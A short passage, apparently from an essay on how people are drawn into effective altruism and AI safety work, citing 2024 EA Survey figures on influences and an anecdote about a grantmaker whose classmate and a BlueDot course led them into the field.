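Most people also have several influences. Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named an average of 3.7 things that had been important for getting them involved in effective altruism. Among people deeply involved in the movement, 62% named 80,000 Hours and 61% named personal contact with other members, so many must have named both. A survey like this can't show which of the two, if either, made someone think alignment was the main thing.

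A grantmaker from outside the movement said they had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years, but only took it seriously after seeing a job at Coefficient Giving advertised on LinkedIn. An old college classmate who worked there encouraged them to apply and sent links to 80,000 Hours and other advisers. Coefficient Giving rejected the application. The grantmaker then read the links, learned more about the field and took a BlueDot course, and later thought that none of this would probably have happened without the classmate.
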